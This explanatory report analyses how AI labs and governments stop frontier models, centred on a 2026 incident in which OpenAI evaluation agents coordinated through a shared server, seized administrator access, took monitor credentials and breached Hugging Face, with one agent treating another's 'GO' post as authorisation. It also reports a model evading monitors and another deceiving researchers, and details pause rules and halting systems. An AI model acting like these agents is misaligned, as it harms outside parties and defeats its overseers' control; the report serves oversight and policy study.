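In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the server as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know about the message board or what it meant.

On 27 June a security tool flagged agents that were scanning the internal network. The on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report does not give their reasons, though one plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. OpenAI later found that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before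 the alert. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, so more may come out about this decision.

The agents carried on for another week, until their activity crashed the server late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found signs of the administrator access, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

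The stop on 5 July was quick and fairly thorough, but the restart was a mistake because staff had fixed the flaws they found without understanding that agents had been cooperating through the server since May. Two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by then, but apparently neither had made its significance clear to the people in charge. OpenAI allowed only about two days for the kind of testing that O'Brien and colleagues recommend before a restart.

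The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and continued the attack until 13 July. METR found that a large share of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the start of 12 July, but could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not know about its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

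### From the alert to the first stop

After 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of the server's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Agents also gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers.

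For some of that delay, OpenAI was probably trying to work out what to stop. The alert concerned accounts on a shared server, and OpenAI connected it with ExploitGym only later.

By 20 July OpenAI had blocked the evaluation from running at all. Early that day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used for messages. Responders later found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face, and worked out that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, two days before members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

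On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also replaced the keys.

### Finding every copy of a model

Blocking the ExploitGym evaluation stopped only one of the jobs that used the research model. Staff could still load the same weights for another test or for more training. The block also didn't affect the other models OpenAI had derived from the research model, or its *weights checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training that can each run as a model.

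| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What it had not yet dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | ExploitGym runs in progress | New runs, and other work with the same models |
| 20 July | All ExploitGym runs, and outside network access for research containers | Other work with the same models |
| 23 July | All work with the research model's family, according to internal reports | Derived models, and any copy that nobody had reported |
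| 25 July | All training and inference of the research model and models derived from it | One little-used checkpoint |
| 29 July | That checkpoint | No other copy that OpenAI has mentioned |

OpenAI has not explained what was still running between 23 and 25 July. The technical report says that all workloads "were reported shut down" on 23 July, which suggests that the company relied on teams to report their own work. The checkpoint found on 29 July had little traffic. A search for busy servers will tend to find such a copy last, and it might not find a copy that nobody is running until someone loads it.

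OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. If every server must fetch a key before loading the weights, withdrawing the key prevents new copies from starting, although servers that have already loaded the model can keep running it. A record of key requests would also give responders a list of servers to check.

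Locking a model away makes an incident harder to investigate. METR's team could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's team instead worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. An operator needs to secure the logs before it locks the weights, since the logs may be the only evidence available for some time.

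OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents running on it had copied some private data from Hugging Face. METR used the same model, with some safeguards removed, to analyse the transcripts.

### The 30-minute rule

In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company described a new way of deciding when to pause internal work:

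1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
4. If an agent has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
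5. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Up to an hour can therefore pass before the order to pause is given, and carrying it out takes more time. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer Astra models, the monitoring covers all tool use.

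The main change is that staff must now pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June the on-call staff considered whether a stop was required and concluded that it wasn't. The alert was correct, so under the new rule they should have paused the run, two weeks before the breach. However, the rule applies only if the alert counts as severe, and a network scan during a hacking test might not.

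On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, 2 hours and 10 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But responders would have needed to know which work to pause. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. With that tool, responders could have halted every hacking evaluation first and identified the responsible one afterwards.

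The breach lasted three days, but some of its steps took less than an hour. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials for all the others to use. They did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. A pause at 05:38, an hour after the first extraction, could have prevented that only if it had covered every agent that could read the message board. Pausing only the agent that had triggered the alert would have left hundreds of others with the same credentials.

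The rule also relies on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on software that would terminate an evaluation automatically if the paged staff did not respond within "a short period of time", which it has not defined. This would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff responded and let the run continue. The software also has to run somewhere the agents can't reach, since on 19 July they obtained credentials for the security tool that was monitoring them. In the longer term, OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

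The 30-minute rule does not cover the restart, which is when the failure on 7 July occurred. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and its standing safety committees have reviewed the plans. During the breach, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not cover real outside targets. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI is now training models to distrust such instructions. It would be safer still if the harness accepted orders to resume only through a channel that agents cannot write to.

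### What false alarms cost

Pausing by default makes sense when a needless pause does much less harm than a justified one prevents. Suppose that a needless pause wastes $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that a justified one prevents the entire $5 million loss from a breach. Suppose also that responders can clear two-thirds of false alarms within the 30 minutes.

If one severe alert in 100 is real, 33 of the 99 false alarms lead to a pause. Those pauses cost $660,000, far less than the breach. If only one in 1,000 is real, 333 needless pauses cost $6.66 million, and the company would do better to ignore the alerts. The company breaks even at 750 false alarms for each real one.

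An earlier monitor that OpenAI used on its internal coding agents gives some idea of the real volume of alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it checked tens of millions of sessions in five months, and no real conversation reached the highest level of severity. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. A rule that applied only to the highest level would not have paused anything. If the rule had also covered the moderate level, and all of those alerts had been false, it would have caused about 67 needless pauses a month, or $1.3 million at the invented prices above. The severity level that triggers a pause therefore matters more than the 30 minutes.

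Those figures come from coding work. Hacking evaluations are likely to produce many more false alarms, because the task itself involves behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere. The requirement to show "conclusively" that an alert is false gives some protection against staff learning to ignore alerts, if managers enforce it.

A narrower pause costs less. OpenAI has a monitor for long coding sessions that can pause a single session and prompt the user to review it. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. If such a pause wasted $50 instead of $20,000, the break-even point would rise to 300,000 false alarms for each real one. Pausing a single session suits an agent working alone much better than a group of agents that share their findings.

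The summer's events also suggest that pausing early can save a company money. On 27 June OpenAI could have paused one evaluation. After the breach it paused all frontier-model inference in its research clusters for work that could run code or use internet-connected tools, then cleared each workload separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of a separate finding about Astra's hacking ability, so the breach does not account for all of the cost. In late August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

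OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. The company told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but it did not disclose how much of its computing the system covers.

### Whether the alert would have come

Before the breach, OpenAI had monitors reading models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time for a pause under the new rule.

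The estimate is plausible because the agents often stated openly in their reasoning what they were doing. One described itself as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, and it had used what it learned to improve the monitor for its retrospective reviews. It is much easier to recognise an attack after studying it. The METR and Redwood review does not check the estimate, because its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs.

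The estimate may also be a poor guide to newer models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded, and the 30-minute clock does not start for an attack that the monitor misses. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Other companies' monitors miss attacks too. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

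### What carries over to a public model

OpenAI was in an unusually good position to stop these agents because it owned the weights, controlled the harness and had no customers depending on the evaluation. Even so, OpenAI took ten days from the alert on 19 July to shut down the last known copy. Withdrawing a public model would probably be harder, because it would also involve cloud hosts, customers' own software and tasks in progress. However, a company is likely to keep better track of a product than of an experimental checkpoint.

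The agents' behavior carries over less directly to public models. OpenAI had given some of the agents far more computing for reasoning than its products allow. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also ran without the instructions and filters that customers' agents have. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and harness from its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked. The company believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may well be right, but a public model runs in vastly more sessions, so even a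 rate 100 times lower could produce some attacks.

Since September the monitoring has also covered public use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor, similar to the internal one, that checks the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. A false alarm can now interrupt a customer's work and leave it half done, which was not a concern with ExploitGym. If customers ran 10 million agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly stopped one in 100,000, it would interrupt 100 tasks a day. If staff spent half an hour reviewing each one, that would take 50 hours a day. The customer often knows whether an action was authorised and could clear the alarm much faster, but a customer who was using the agent for an attack would clear it too.

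## The labs' own rules on who may stop a model

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for internal work names the teams that must act and sets a deadline. AI companies' published rules for models already in use are much vaguer. Most leading developers have a *safety framework*, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of those steps come before release.

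### Delaying, withholding and withdrawing

News reports use "pause" for several different decisions. A company may delay training, withhold a finished model, or withdraw one that people already use.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pretraining would start in January, at least six weeks late. The company wanted the time for security and alignment work, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Customers kept every model they had, and there was no running job to interrupt.

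OpenAI's training pause in August followed from a written rule. After a few days of tests on its Astra model, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, and it published that finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI goes further and argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

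On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October as a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI gave up expected sales, but GPT-6 Astra stayed available and no customer's software broke.

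Withdrawing a deployed model is harder than delaying training or withholding a release, because it breaks customers' software and can stop agents partway through tasks. A company that has delayed training or withheld a model has shown some willingness to lose money for safety, but this doesn't show that it could withdraw a popular model at short notice outside working hours.

A lab can stop an open-weight model only by delaying or withholding its release. When OpenAI postponed one in July 2025, Aidan Clark, one of its research leaders, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

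### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of staff that reviews evidence about a model before release. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group receives one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

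The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy, and the group cannot block them. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, since the framework expressly denies members the ability to "filibuster".

The group depends on other staff for its evidence, and how many of them remain is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

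The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the OpenAI nonprofit, which controls the company that builds and sells the models. OpenAI restructured that company in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. In return for not objecting, California obtained a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), with several terms about the committee:

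- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- It has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- Its chair, Zico Kolter at the time of the agreement, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

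Delaware also required that, within a year, the nonprofit have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Eight months earlier, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had already described the committee as able to delay a release until it was satisfied. OpenAI could have weakened the committee quietly then, but it must now give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes. The agreement does not let the attorney general order a stop.

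The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, considers the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company. A defender could answer that a veto can work without being used, since managers may not propose a release they expect to be refused. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision doesn't settle the matter, because under the framework chief executive Sam Altman could have withheld the model without the committee.

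It is less clear whether the committee can force OpenAI to withdraw a model. The agreement refers to halting a *release*, which most naturally means stopping a model that is not yet out. But the framework lets the full board reverse a decision or require a different course, which presumably includes reversing an approval to deploy. Neither document sets out a procedure for doing so.

The framework also tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles persuasion and emotional effects elsewhere. A fault like the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have fallen outside the framework, so the people who ran the product would have decided whether to stop the model.

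The framework may also be out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached the critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI still described the revision as future work. On 1 September it rated Astra critical under the existing framework.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from September 2023. Until a rewrite in February 2026, it relied heavily on a *responsible scaling officer*, an executive who had to approve training and deployment decisions along with the chief executive. Either of them could therefore block a model.

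The rewrite, version 3.0, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A later revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, a freedom it used for the delay in November.

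Discretion allowed Anthropic to act on a general concern that no rule would have covered, but it also allows the company not to act. In August, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It slowed down three months later. Outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the policy.

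Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body set up to elect a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, version 3.0 requires approval from both the board and the Trust when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by *marginal risk*, the danger its model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

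Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. These powers help the trustees learn of dangers but don't let them stop a model. Replacing directors could eventually change the company's decision, though not during an emergency.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability only after a corporate governance body accepted the argument for its safety. Meta's 2025 framework called for stopping development of a model rated a critical risk, and for not releasing one rated a high risk until Meta had reduced the risk.

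### The rules for a model already in use

The table covers the clearest published rules on withdrawal. Anthropic's are from the policy it used before the rewrite.

| Rules | Who may order it | Trigger | Time limit | Who approves the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | By implication, the chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | A fast-developing risk of severe harm | None | Not stated |
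| Anthropic (October 2024 to February 2026) | Not stated | Required safeguards missing, with no adequate substitute | "Promptly" | Not stated, but the safeguards had to be in place |
| xAI (2025) | Not stated | Leaving the system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | None | Not stated |

Anthropic's old rule was the firmest because it required the company to replace the model with a less capable one, though Anthropic expected to use interim measures first to reduce the risk. xAI's framework provides only that the company "may" shut a system down temporarily. Anthropic did not announce a new withdrawal procedure in its notes on versions 3.0 to 3.3.

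Readers must partly infer from OpenAI's framework who may stop a model. In an emergency, the advisory group urgently reviews a report while its chair works with the company's leadership on an immediate response. The framework doesn't define "urgently" or list withdrawing the model among the responses. If OpenAI finds evidence that safeguards are failing, the framework prescribes checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards.

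OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds an incident response plan. Teams assess the severity of an incident, contain it, look for the cause and decide whether the law requires a report. But the framework does not identify who can take a model out of service. If new evidence undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating its report on the model, but the model could stay in use throughout.

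OpenAI's controls over its own research are much more precise. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It appears to be the company-wide halting tool that OpenAI was developing after the Hugging Face breach. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, it works in four steps:

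1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped.
2. Control Room marks that job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the inference software checks whether it still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which can keep an old permission valid for a short time. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. OpenAI's monitoring also halts a training job without a human decision if the model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

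Refusing everything by default suits research, but on a public service a fault in the control system would cut off every customer, and an attacker who disabled the system could cause a worldwide outage. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI told 凤凰网 that its public services run on a more centralised system that already has takedown and emergency procedures, but the report doesn't include how long these procedures take.

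### Who should hold the power

Because the switch takes only 35 seconds, nearly all of the delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. That is a good reason to give on-call engineers the power to stop a model, since they are awake when the alert arrives and need nobody's permission. But they may not know enough to use that power well. OpenAI's on-call staff lacked the necessary knowledge in June 2026, when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

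Engineers may also stop models too often. Suppose a company lets 200 engineers withdraw its main model, and each does so by mistake once in 20 years. Customers would suffer ten needless outages a year. If a second engineer had to approve each withdrawal, and caught nine out of ten mistakes, there would be only one needless outage a year, though withdrawing the model might take a few minutes longer. Requiring a second approval would also make it harder for a disgruntled employee, or a thief with one employee's password, to shut down the service.

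A safety officer can know the models' risks in detail and need not be responsible for sales. But the officer depends on the chief executive, who may be able to dismiss the officer or, as with OpenAI's advisory group, decide without them. A company could reduce this dependence by letting only the board dismiss the officer. It would also need deputies, because one person cannot be on call every night.

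The chief executive can see all the consequences of a stop, including those for a hospital that relies on the model and a contract that the company would break. They can also get every department and cloud host to act at once. The usual objection to giving the chief executive this authority is commercial pressure, which is especially strong now because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public.

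OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but its own staff decide whether they are met, and the company would benefit from lowering the safeguards.

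Defenders of executive authority can point out that both companies held back in the autumn of 2026 despite these pressures, and that deserves some credit. But neither decision withdrew a product that was already earning money, so executives have yet to face that harder choice.

A board can be more independent than managers, particularly when its directors are barred from considering profit, as in OpenAI's agreement with California. But it is slower and gets most of its information from the managers it supervises. Directors who meet a few times a year are badly placed to judge an alert at 3 a.m., but they could reasonably decide whether a model should return after a serious incident, because by then there is time to gather evidence and managers have a strong incentive to declare the problem solved.

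The argument for an outside body is that a company should not be the only judge of a danger to everyone else. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that interest in Congress grew in August 2026 after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's model had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up its test incorrectly. A lab's internal rules might not have applied to that company's staff.

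Outsiders usually know less about the model and its customers than the lab does, and a government could shut down a model to punish a company it dislikes. Supporters can answer that lawmakers could require written reasons, an early expiry date and quick review by a court. A government order has already shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

These positions conflict less if authority depends on how long the stop lasts. On-call staff could pause a model for an hour, a safety officer could extend the pause for a few days, and anything longer would need the chief executive or the board. After a severe incident, someone other than the person responsible for the product would approve the restart. A mistaken one-hour pause would harm customers, but much less than leaving a dangerous model running for days until a board could meet. None of the published frameworks described here divides authority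 this way.

### Running tasks and drills

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks has a rule for customers' agents that are partway through a task when the company withdraws a model. Anthropic's notes on its current policy don't mention one either. The person ordering a stop would therefore have to decide during the emergency whether to halt the agents immediately or let them finish their current tasks, or leave the choice to the software's default.

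Control Room's default halts an agent almost immediately, because a stopped agent gets no more output from the model. That is acceptable for most research jobs, but if the agent was issuing refunds for a customer, it could be unclear whether the last payment went through.

OpenAI has moved backwards on safety drills. Its 2023 framework recommended holding one at least once a year to prepare the company for a fast-moving emergency. The 2025 version "deprioritized" drills in favour of continuous *red-teaming*, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention drills for withdrawing a model, although it provides for reviews after incidents and security exercises.

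Red-teaming is useful and happens far more often than once a year. It can show that a filter fails, but not whether the chief executive's delegate answers the phone at night, whether each cloud host acts on the request, or whether the older model has enough servers to take over the traffic. A company could find out by practising a pause on a small group of volunteer customers, with agents running, and timing each step.

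## The government-ordered shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That evening the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

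Both products run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. The security expert Alex Stamos says in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that Anthropic trained Fable to refuse offensive tasks and added a classifier, a simpler program that checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks suspicious ones.

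### Three days from launch to shutdown

The times below are US Eastern and come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and IsDown's copies of two customer notices, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

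| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
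| 12 June, 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 26 June | Commerce allows approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government decided less than a day after Amazon's call. Carrying out the order took about three and a half hours if measured to the public notice, or a little over four and a half if measured to about 10 pm, by which time users had lost Fable 5, according to Axios. Some of that time may have been spent passing the order from Commerce to Anthropic and then to AWS.

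The government had an earlier chance to object. Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) notes that ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for officials to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection. Stopping Fable 5 before launch would not have broken anyone's software, but officials could not have acted on a bypass that Amazon had not yet reported.

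### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. The letter separately restricted sending the models to any destination outside the United States. As a result, only US citizens and permanent residents inside the country could clearly keep using them.

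A provider can estimate a user's location from their IP address, so Anthropic could have blocked most people abroad fairly quickly. But an IP address does not reveal citizenship. Requests from a Canadian engineer and an American engineer in the same Seattle office would look the same to Anthropic.

API customers are even harder to sort by nationality, because the account belongs to a business and Anthropic may know nothing about the person using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that the restriction could also apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes prompts to a controlled model. If an American employee starts an agent and a colleague from India reads the results, it isn't obvious whose nationality the provider should check.

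An imperfect check would not have solved the problem. Suppose that Fable 5 had 10 million users in the United States, that one in ten was a foreign national, and that Anthropic could classify people correctly 99% of the time. Anthropic would still have let through 10,000 foreign nationals, each a possible breach of the order, and wrongly blocked 90,000 Americans and permanent residents. Asking users to tick a box would have been quick, but they could easily have lied. Checking passports would have taken far longer than an evening.

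The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a restriction could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Commerce eventually dropped nationality as the test. Its letter of 26 June allowed named organisations and "their foreign national employees" to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could apply that rule because it knows which organisation holds each account. A provider can target a shutdown only by using information it already records or can find out in time, such as the account, the model version or the kind of request.

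### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment going to particular buyers in China, and that they are normally secret. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June.

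Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement made unlicensed access by foreigners unlawful, and Anthropic had no licence, but Commerce did not formally order it to switch anything off. The requirement applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not promise customers a date for the models' return.

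The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision is a poor basis for the letter, which covered every foreigner in every country, including allies.

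Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone exported anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only people with direct access, such as staff.
- **Particular outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
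- **Any use of the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to defend. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce itself advised that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power.

Commerce could answer that remote access can give away the technology through *distillation*, which is training a copycat model on large numbers of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. So the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make remote access an export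 either.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. The later analyses, which could examine the provisions the letter cited, are more skeptical. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

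The letter's main advantage for the government was speed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said that the government had evaluated the risk itself, which he said was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

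### What each side said about the bypass

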